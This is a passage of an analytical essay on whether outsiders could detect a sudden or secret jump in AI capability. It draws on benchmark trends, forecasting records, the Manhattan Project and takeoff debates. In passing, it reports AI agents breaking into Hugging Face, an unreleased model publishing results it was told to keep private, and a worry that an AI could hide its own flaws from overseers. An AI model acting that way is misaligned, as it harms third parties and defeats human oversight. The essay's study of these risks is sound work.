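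That dispute was about much weaker models and compared models of different sizes instead of successive releases, but both sides' points still apply. Partial credit can make progress visible earlier. But the all-or-nothing score is often what matters to other people, because a network attack that fails at step 49 may do no harm, while one that gets through step 50 may do a great deal. Partial credit also gives warning only if somebody knows beforehand which smaller skills to measure, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards from abilities that others had already found.

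### Hacking as the hard case

AI models' hacking ability has grown faster than official estimates projected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks would take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

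A defender planning six months ahead would have expected task length to grow by a factor of about 1.7 under the first estimate and about 2.4 under the second. AISI made the second estimate internally in February, so the public may still have been using the slower figure when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, six weeks after its staff had begun using the model.

AISI also tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If the steps were equally hard and independent, those results would imply about 98.4% and 96.3% reliability per step. A difference of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the success rate, although ten attempts are too few to be sure the models differ. The version of Mythos Preview AISI had tested earlier was weaker and had not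 solved a second simulated network, which the newer version completed three times. A model's ability can therefore change noticeably without a new name or release.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, pointed out that Mythos Preview was close to trend on the broad index. Epoch AI's table has no score for Mythos Preview, but it lists 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, the comparable model that Anthropic released in June. If Mythos Preview would have scored the same on 7 April, it was about 3 points above a trend line that starts at GPT-5 and rises 14 points a year, which put it less than three months ahead of trend. The margin of error on Fable 5's score is also about 3 points.

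Marcus seems to be right about general ability, and AISI about hacking. One skill can improve sharply without much change in an average of nearly 40 tests, so the average is the wrong number for someone deciding whether to fix a hospital's computers this month or next year. It is more useful for judging whether AI as a whole has suddenly departed from its trend, and in April 2026 it showed little sign of that.

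AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-time break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Its estimates for long tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more. It also limited how much text each model could process, to keep the scores low enough to compare. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a figure.

### When models outgrow the tests

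METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of what agents can do, has the same problem. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to find the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty and doesn't directly measure how long an agent can work by itself. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

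This method needs some tasks that are too hard for the model, so it lost precision as models improved, when a precise number would have been most useful. Once a model succeeds on nearly all of the longest tasks, the data can't be used to tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. In a progress report, METR (2026) called its expanded set of tasks "now nearly saturated". In May it added an early version of Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

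Equal percentage increases in the horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A steadily improving model can appear to advance quickly through the easier range and then slow down.

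METR added much longer tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also tested models on more open-ended work that matters for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two of the results from MIT Technology Review. Models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

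These results are reassuring about the present, since an AI that cannot choose good research questions still needs people to choose them. They are less useful for warning of a jump. An intelligence explosion would depend heavily on judgement, which is the hardest ability to test because nobody can mark the answers automatically. An AI's judgement could therefore improve a lot before public scores moved much.

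### Models missing from the graph

Public trends leave out models that developers have not released. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It also lacks the staff to test every model. In August 2026 its page still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which had been on sale since April.

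METR inspected Anthropic and estimated that its models' scores on the company's own version of Epoch's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would have supported a milder reading, in which scores jumped once, at Mythos, and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks that reading fails once the internal models are included.

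The same figures can be read another way, because part of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with the leaders, as Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. An outsider following only the frontier would reasonably not count that part as an acceleration of the whole field. But Naam also complains that Anthropic has published too little for anyone else to settle the question.

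### How forecasters did

Professional and amateur forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022 and later compared the predictions with what happened. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, had given it 2.3%. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, experts had given a 21% chance to the score AI reached by mid-2025, and superforecasters about 9%.

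Several surprises in the same direction suggest a bias, and here the people with the best general forecasting record did worse than the specialists. The Institute has since found signs that the median expert on its current panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

Prediction markets were not much better in 2026. In May, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* thought the year's best score would most likely be between 60% and 70%. They gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more, which Astra achieved about four months later. The market was small, and the traders could not have known that Epoch AI would repair so many of the problems in June. Even a test's designers can misjudge how well AI will do on it. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people to learn an unfamiliar game, but Astra used fewer than the median person on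 96% of the levels.

Forecasts of useful work, by contrast, have sometimes been too high. Naam compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the models handled tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his adjustments) and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that convert index scores into time horizons were 33 and 41 times too high. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, was more than 100 times too high, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

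Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. An expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. That is still large. Naam's figures are good evidence that a jump on a benchmark need not increase what a company can get done by as much.

These measurements are weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker does not need to succeed 80% of the time. If 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of breaking into a system, the chance that at least one would get in would be about 99.9%. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they learned, so their chances were not independent, but a measure of reliable office work would still have been of little use in judging the danger they posed.

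## The atomic bomb as a precedent for secret development

Published trends help little when a developer hides its work. The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a decisive technology built in secret, and historians can now say fairly precisely who knew what, and when. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, uses it as a reference case for later technologies, including AI. He warns that a single case from a world war can suggest dangers but cannot predict how the development of a later technology will go.

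### A secret project with 125,000 workers

The United States built the bomb through the Manhattan Project, which began in earnest in September 1942. At its peak in June 1944 it employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one American in a thousand. Bad working conditions led to high turnover, so about 500,000 people worked on it at some point. From 1939 to the end of the war the American programme cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. That equalled only nine days of the country's war spending, which made it easier to hide.

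Most of the work happened at three sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated the rare form of uranium used in bombs and received 60% of the money. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium and received 20%. The laboratory at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs and received only 4%.

The secret was easier to keep because only a small part of the workforce had to understand the bomb. About two thirds of the labour went into construction, and a builder can pour concrete without knowing what the building is for. The project's managers told most people only what their own task required, and RAND now recommends the same compartmentalisation for protecting AI research. At Oak Ridge, operators kept the dials on the separation machines within set limits, and nobody told them what the machines were separating. Even Harry Truman, the vice-president, got a full briefing only after he became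 president in April 1945.

### Who knew before Hiroshima

The public learned of the bomb on 6 August 1945, when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. There was no warning time, because the public had no evidence that the weapon worked until it had done irreversible harm. The idea was already public, however. In April 1939, *The New York Times* had discussed the possibility of huge explosions from fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei.

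The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had no inside information, but he worked out that there was a secret programme because prominent American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. In 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. (Ord dates the Soviet realisation to 1940, which seems too early.) Flyorov could infer from the gap in the journals that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, but not how far they had got.

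Soviet intelligence knew much more, and earlier. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of Britain's MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Soviets had it at about the same time as the American scientists, perhaps slightly before. The British had sent the Americans a copy, but the head of the American committee had filed it away without showing it to his scientists.

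The best-placed spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who joined the British programme in 1941 and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. He gave the Soviets a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Another spy, George Koval, was a radiation officer at Oak Ridge, so the Soviets had sources at both the Los Alamos laboratory and the project's largest plant. One Soviet estimate put the material they received at 10,000 typewritten pages. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

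German physicists were far less aware that a bomb was coming, although they had started early. Germany held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939, and by July 1940 its scientists had worked out that plutonium could fuel a bomb. In April 1942 their reactor experiment produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. But they had wrongly rejected graphite as a reactor material because of a bad measurement, and their government never paid for a project on the American scale.

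After Germany's defeat, the Allies held ten of these scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The scientists were "completely staggered" by the news of Hiroshima and at first thought it was a bluff to make Japan surrender, according to the British report in German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. They had believed they were far ahead of the Allies, according to *Bomb Apologetics*.

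The physicists soon developed a self-serving explanation for their failure, so these first reactions are better evidence than what they said later. They were surprised partly by the scale of the American effort. Atomic Archive's *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall* quotes Horst Korsching as saying that the Americans must be capable of cooperating "on a tremendous scale", and that this would have been impossible in Germany.

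American secrecy had therefore worked best against the American public and the defeated enemy, and worst against the Soviet Union, which became America's main rival. This was partly because the Soviets put more effort into spying. They had built large spy networks before the war, while the Germans seem to have learned little from their spying.

### The Soviet bomb as Washington saw it

Four years later, the Americans misjudged a secret programme themselves. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's estimates of when this would happen over the preceding three years. The table treats a year given alone as 1 January and "mid" as 30 June.

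| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most likely date | How late the earliest date was |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | None given | 4 months |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given | 4 months |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 | 16 months |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 10 months |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 10 months |

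Even the earliest dates were too late, and the "most probable" date, mid-1953, was almost four years late. According to Steury, the projections became more precise but less accurate. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the agency's estimate had been off by only a few months. He was relying on the mid-1950 date, which the CIA had called only "remotely possible", according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*.

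The June 1947 estimate is the most instructive because it started from a deliberately pessimistic assumption, that the Soviets already had a small test reactor and would proceed from there at the American pace. The Americans had taken about 31 months to get from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first test, in July 1945, so the same pace from June 1947 would lead to a Soviet test in January 1950. This worst case was nearly right, but the analysts moved away from it because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium.

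They based this belief on prewar geological surveys, which missed usable deposits in the Urals. But a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making about 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the entire United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. Pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and shipping records showed the Bitterfeld calcium going to a Soviet uranium plant. Analysts calculated that this was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but they trusted the surveys.

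Steury blames a general failure to put the evidence together. The CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. OpenAI failed in much the same way before the Hugging Face break-in. The CIA also assumed that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviets, and its method did not account for the advantage they had from already knowing that a bomb could work.

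### Five days to a trace, 25 to an announcement

The United States was much better at detecting the Soviet test than at predicting it. Burr (2009) describes how, on 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes. Further flights, and rainwater that the navy had been collecting in Alaska and Washington, confirmed that the particles came from a bomb.

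Hillenkoetter told Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" on 9 September, in a report that Foreign Policy later reproduced. Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after the explosion, although the Soviets had intended to say nothing and did not know that the Americans could detect a test. Three days before the announcement, CIA analysts were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

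The system had come into regular use only that spring. If the Soviets had tested a year earlier, the Americans might have gone on thinking they had a monopoly. Because the system detected explosions, it could not give warning before the bomb existed. The Soviets had wanted secrecy partly to avoid giving America a reason to speed up, and the news did help to prompt an American policy paper the next spring that called for massive military spending.

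### Why the date was the surprise

The basic science was public. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 and published almost immediately. A bomb also needs a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Leo Szilard had thought of this in 1933 and kept it secret, but once physicists had read about fission, three others worked it out independently within about a week. Szilard tried to persuade them to keep quiet, but a French team published in the spring of 1939. After that, every major power was bound to know that a bomb might be possible.

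The cost and the date were far harder to predict. In May 1939 the physicist Francis Perrin estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of suitable uranium, or 13 tons if it were surrounded by a material that reflected neutrons back. Nine months later, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated "a pound or two". The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kg. The MAUD report's estimate of 10 kg was closer, but the plants that made the uranium cost more than 40 times what the report had estimated. With errors that large, a government could not tell whether the bomb would take three years or 30.

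People inside the Manhattan Project became much better at predicting as it went on. They developed two quite different bombs in parallel and had them ready for use within three days of each other. Outsiders' predictions did not improve nearly as much, so the gap between insiders' and outsiders' ability to predict was widest just before the bombs were ready.

Published facts were also useful only to people who knew why they mattered. The Soviets published accurate measurements of graphite in a leading American journal, and the Germans apparently never noticed. An American article on neptunium, which decays into plutonium, appeared in 1940, but the Soviets did not use it until three years later, after their spies had alerted them to plutonium.

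Trying to hide a fact can draw attention to it. The US government released the Smyth Report, its official account of the atomic bomb project, on 12 August 1945, then removed a sentence about a problem that can shut down a reactor. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the missing sentence that the problem was important.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

People have used the Manhattan Project as both a model and a warning for AI. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said in 2025 that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project". Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his co-authors opposed a Manhattan Project-style race for AI and wanted research spread widely, with governments, companies and universities working together. In part IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", former OpenAI researcher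 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that a consensus about superintelligence will form as results come in, much as physicists gradually came to believe a bomb was possible. He expects a government project to follow.

The parallel is strongest in that people can know something is possible without knowing when it will arrive. Companies and governments have discussed very capable AI for years, so a secret project would mainly hide how close it was. Learning that somebody else has succeeded can also change how much rivals are willing to spend. The Soviets expanded their programme immediately after Hiroshima proved that a bomb worked. Similarly, a mistaken rumour set OpenAI to work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

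Ord draws his main lesson for AI from Soviet spying. Even at Los Alamos, in wartime, important ideas reached the Soviets within roughly two months to two years. He concludes that a developer can't count on building powerful AI first and using its lead to make the system safe afterwards, because its rivals would be just behind. He admits that Soviet spies had unusual advantages, particularly the number of educated people in Britain and America who sympathised with communism.

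Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking a danger that affected them. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere. His colleagues calculated, correctly, that it could not happen. But nobody outside the project reviewed those calculations, and the people doing them badly wanted the bomb to work. Ord gives a later example of how wrong such experts could be. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of five million tons of TNT, and it released three times as much. A company that judges the safety of its own internal-only model is in a similar position, though the pressure on it is commercial rather than wartime.

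### Where it fails

Flyorov's method would work less well on AI companies. The silence of American physicists suggested secret work because they normally published quickly. AI companies publish some results and routinely withhold others, so a missing paper could mean a breakthrough or ordinary caution about competitors.

In other ways the companies are much worse at keeping secrets than the Manhattan Project was. They need to sell products, and their employees change jobs, talk to journalists and sometimes resign in public. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* also cites figures showing that nearly half of the top AI researchers originally came from China, and doubts that a secret American project could complete background checks on many of the people it would want to hire.

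AI also has many more uses than an atomic bomb. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* describes it as an input to thousands of products, so a government could protect its military uses without taking over the whole industry. If that is right, the public would keep seeing commercial models while the most dangerous uses stayed secret. The nuclear programme gave the public nothing comparable before the first explosion.

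The biggest difference between AI and the atomic bomb is how quickly a thief can use what he steals. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. The Soviets had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by October 1945, but they still needed uranium, reactors and chemical plants, and didn't test their own bomb until almost four years later.

A powerful model also does not have to produce anything like fallout. Large data centres are visible, but a new model can run in an existing one, and its tests leave no particles in the air. American planes detected the Soviet bomb after a test in a remote part of Kazakhstan, whereas Hugging Face found traces of OpenAI's agents because it was their victim.

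## Whether one company or a small group could get far ahead unseen

The Manhattan Project needed 125,000 workers and enormous factories, but an AI project might need far less. In one scenario, a small group discovers a method efficient enough to build a very powerful AI with little money or equipment. In another, a leading company has its own AI systems do its research, improves them quickly and stops telling outsiders how capable they are.

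### A brain in a box in a basement

Yudkowsky expected something like the small-group scenario when he debated Hanson. In a passage reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he predicted a "fast, local increase in capability" that would take "weeks or hours" and produce an AI far smarter than anything else. By 2011 people knew the idea as "a brain in a box in a basement". *Tracing the steps* describes an AI that starts very small, gets better and outcompetes the rest of the world.

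The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a version of this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him, because they expect large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to improve smoothly until they are superintelligent. Byrnes thinks superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI, closer to the human brain, and never from LLMs.

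He takes the brain as proof that a much better learning method exists. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and people have invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. He guesses that once somebody understands the method, training a human-level AI from scratch will take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step.

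Byrnes expects the step to superintelligence to take two years at most, and perhaps only a single training run. If so, outsiders would get almost no warning. The developers might still be testing the AI when it became superintelligent, so there would be no release and hardly any internal use for others to notice. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to train it, so a government watching the largest data centres would probably miss it. The early research would probably be public, but its small demonstrations would seem unimportant, as the American article on neptunium seemed to the Soviets in 1940.

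### Why most researchers expect weaker versions first

Hanson still rejects the idea. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), he argues that it is rare for an advance to be both sudden and large, for a technology to improve abilities across the board, or for one project to keep a powerful technology secret for long. A runaway AI would need all three, and he puts the overall probability at "much less than one percent". But his estimate also assumes that the AI becomes an agent and that its goals change radically, so it isn't the probability that somebody gets far ahead in secret. He also doubts that owners who test and monitor a profitable AI would fail to notice such changes, but OpenAI's experience with its agents' message board makes this argument less convincing.

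*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to forecasting from past trends, arguing that they do not constrain the future unless we have reason to think the same causes are at work. The objection is fair, but Byrnes's mechanism is also a guess about an algorithm nobody has found.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has since become the main defender of the gradual view, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He concluded that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI first, and that this version will already change the world a great deal.

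His test for a slow takeoff, as recorded by the research group AI Impacts, is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy normally grows, so the public could hardly miss it. That makes "slow" a little misleading, and Bostrom reserved the word for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries.

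A critic in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* applied Christiano's argument to Byrnes's brain-like AI. Early versions would be inefficient, so they would first become useful on very large computers. Somebody with a much bigger cluster would have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Researchers could also combine an early version with LLMs, which would spread out the gains.

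Byrnes replied that half of a brain-like algorithm may do nothing impressive, because the missing parts would hold it back until the work was nearly finished, with 30 person-years or less remaining. Another commenter compared this to copying a steam engine piece by piece, where the engine may not run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes also compared LLMs to the older programs that played the board game Go reasonably well, and brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which taught itself and quickly surpassed every human. The critic pointed out that this comparison favours the gradual view. If LLMs resemble the older Go programs, they will automate a lot of human work before the new method arrives, and the new method will use vast computing power.

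The disagreement is over whether an incomplete version of the new method would already be useful. The critic's position seems more likely, since engineers have strong commercial reasons to put a half-finished method to use. Events have also weakened two of Byrnes's supporting points. He suggested that the Riemann hypothesis might have a simple answer nobody had found, but the proof Alpöge produced with Claude has 17 million lines. Byrnes also expected LLMs to remain research aids comparable to a search engine, but Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive step. Neither development rules out a more efficient kind of AI.

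### Past jumps and the DeepSeek shock

AI Impacts has also studied how often technologies jump. It found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate, including the first atomic bombs and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. These examples show that large jumps happen, but not how common they are, because the researchers looked for likely cases. Whether an event counts as a jump also depends on the measure. The bomb was an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram, but much less clearly one in explosive power per dollar.

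The atomic bomb and the telegraph cable both took large organisations and a lot of money, and the world knew about the cable project before it succeeded.

A more recent test came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it reported was comparable to OpenAI's o1. A week later, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Investors were alarmed that a little-known company had apparently caught up so cheaply. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost under $6 million, but this figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

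The DeepSeek episode supports the view that a smaller company can approach the frontier with few outsiders noticing, but it is weak support for the basement scenario. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 specialised chips, and it was following OpenAI, which had first shown o1 about four months before R1 came out. DeepSeek had also published its V3 report in December, so specialists could read the evidence a month before most investors reacted and share prices fell at the end of January.

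The computation needed to train a model of a given ability was already falling. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and his co-author estimate that it falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 2,048 chips would fit on one chip of the same kind after about seven years. By then, the companies with the most chips would have much more capable models.

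### A company that automates its own research

The same trends make the second scenario easier to imagine. MacAskill and his co-author estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of that power does ten times as much work as the year before. The amount of work AI can do therefore grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

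Suppose AI and human researchers each contribute one unit of research effort in one year. A year later AI contributes 25 units and humans 1.04, so total effort has risen about 13-fold. Progress would speed up by less than that, because researchers also need chips for experiments and have to wait for results. The calculation also assumes that current trends continue until AI can replace researchers.

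Christiano's argument does not rule out this scenario, because progress that is gradual inside a company can look like a jump from outside. If a company releases a model every six months while its research speeds up, each release will be a bigger step than the last. If it stops releasing its best models, the public may not see the progress at all.

Even gradual progress may be quick. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson modelled a gradual takeoff and predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. He predicted significantly superhuman AI within another year.

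The faster AI improves, the more progress a lag in disclosure hides. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The table gives illustrative figures for how much progress a lag would hide at that pace and at four times that pace.

| Disclosure lag | Hidden progress at 15 points a year | Hidden progress at 60 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2 points | 7 points |
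| Four months | 5 points | 20 points |
| Nine months | 11 points | 45 points |

Twenty points is about the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out two years later. At the current pace, a four-month lag would inconvenience anyone trying to follow the field, but at four times that pace, it would leave governments making policy for a model the equivalent of two years out of date.

### Is research already speeding up?

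Both OpenAI and Anthropic report that AI does a growing share of their research. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities.

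These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74% of the original time, making the company about 1.35 times as fast. People could also use the time they saved to run more experiments, though some of those would have to wait for chips.

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have been rising almost twice as fast since October 2025. This is better evidence because it concerns results. But the public frontier has stayed close to its earlier trend, with no sustained doubling of pace.

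The difference may come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. But a secret acceleration would look similar in its early months, with one company's internal models improving faster than anything on sale. Readers can't tell these explanations apart from the public index, which makes METR's access to unreleased models valuable.

More than 20 researchers published a joint paper on the subject in September 2026. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, along with OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Some of their tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. Such extrapolations assume that skill at well-defined tasks will extend to choosing good research questions, but METR's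 recent tests of open-ended research work gave little sign of this.

### Why a company might hide it, and how it could pay

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo explains why a company might keep AGI (artificial general intelligence) secret. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He predicts that the company's leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and governments shutting them down or slowing them. They might also worry that their own government would take over the company, or that a foreign state would steal the model and close the gap.

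A company with an excellent automated researcher would have less reason to sell access to its best model than companies do now, because it might earn more in the long run by using that model to improve the next one.

Money is a serious obstacle to a secret project, because investors usually want to see growing sales. But the company could keep selling weaker models, which are cheaper to run and less dangerous if stolen, or offer a narrow service to a few rich customers, such as trading firms. If the project cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, it would not be unprecedented. Private companies paid for the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. But those backers could inspect what they were paying for. A company seeking $100 billion for a project it refused to describe would still have to show its results to some investors, and any of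 them could reveal the secret.

### Could staff raise the alarm?

The more people know a secret, the less likely it is to last. For example, if each insider independently has a 0.05% chance of leaking it in any month, *n* insiders will keep it for six months with probability 0.9995^(6*n*). The table also has a column for insiders who are ten times as likely to leak.

| Insiders | Secret survives six months at 0.05% a month | At 0.5% a month |
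|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86% | 22% |
| 200 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 5% | Almost 0% |

In practice, leaks aren't independent of each other. One resignation can encourage others, a frightening discovery could alarm everybody at once, and strict monitoring could make everyone less likely to leak. Still, a company that wanted to keep an advance secret would have a strong reason to tell as few people as possible.

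Automated research would help a company get far ahead unseen. A few scientists could direct thousands of AI agents, while the company moved everyone else to ordinary products to avoid a visible wave of departures. It could also use AI to look for signs that an employee was about to leak information. Agents don't go home or change jobs, and the company can read their messages and erase their memories, treatment that human staff would find intolerable.

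Events in 2026 suggest that this workforce would keep secrets less reliably than it might seem. OpenAI's agents left evidence on other companies' servers, and one of its unreleased models published benchmark results that it had been told to keep private. To keep a secret while using thousands of agents, a company would need much better containment than OpenAI had that summer.

An employee who does speak out also has to be believed. The public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI, so a message that the intelligence explosion has begun could easily be mistaken for marketing. Internal documents, logs of the AI doing research by itself, or a result that outsiders can check, such as a proof, would be more persuasive. Mills' article on unreleased models included no such evidence, so readers could not tell how much stronger those models were.

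### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo thinks training AGI in secret would be feasible, but unsafe and unethical. He guessed that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its developer announces it, and expected leading developers to extend this gap once AI was automating their research. GPT-4's gap of six months fit his estimate. The gaps in the 2026 cases were shorter, at six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview and 11 days for the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so companies have not yet extended the gap as he feared.

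He argues that a few dozen people would have to establish whether the AI was trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He worries most about flaws that lead an AI to prevent people from noticing and fixing them. He expects a hurried, largely automated project to produce at least a few such flaws, and one could be catastrophic if the AI was more capable than its overseers and had access to everything. The few people in charge would also have every reason to believe that their safety measures had worked.

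Kokotajlo's ethical argument would apply even if the AI were perfectly obedient. Whoever controlled it would have unprecedented power over everyone else, and the rest of society would have had no say. He expects the company to involve the White House, partly to protect itself. A president who already knew about the project would tend to see a whistleblower as a traitor, while one who learned of it from the whistleblower might shut it down.

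The AI Futures Project recommends that executives promise publicly not to do this. Companies would publish their best internal test scores once a model reached an agreed level, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. They would also publish their reasons for thinking the work was safe and let staff criticise those reasons in public. Kokotajlo estimates that ten to 1,000 times as much brainpower would then go into checking for problems. Companies would keep the weights secret so that terrorists could not run the models themselves.

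The main objection to announcing a breakthrough is that it would make rivals race harder. Kokotajlo used to agree, but he now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out even if the American public does not.

The Navier–Stokes episode counts against his first reason. OpenAI started work on the problem because it heard a rumour about its competitors, so it had evidently not been doing everything it could. But the rumour was inaccurate, and a proper announcement might have caused less of a scramble. Secrecy also did harm in August, when outsiders thought Anthropic was racing ahead although it had paused some of its training. His second reason is stronger, given how much Soviet spies learned at Los Alamos and how poorly AI companies protect their research ideas.

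### What makes secrecy difficult

Large data centres show up on satellite images, and their owners have to arrange electricity supplies years in advance, so outsiders can narrow the list of companies that could attempt an intelligence explosion to a handful. These signs are poor evidence of when one begins, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are serving customers or running automated researchers, and most of the construction would be over before the secret work started.

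Someone outside a company could compare the number of chips it owns with the number it seems to need to serve its customers. It would be suspicious if half the chips were unaccounted for. But outsiders would need to know how many people use each model and how much computing power each answer takes, and companies don't publish precise figures for either.

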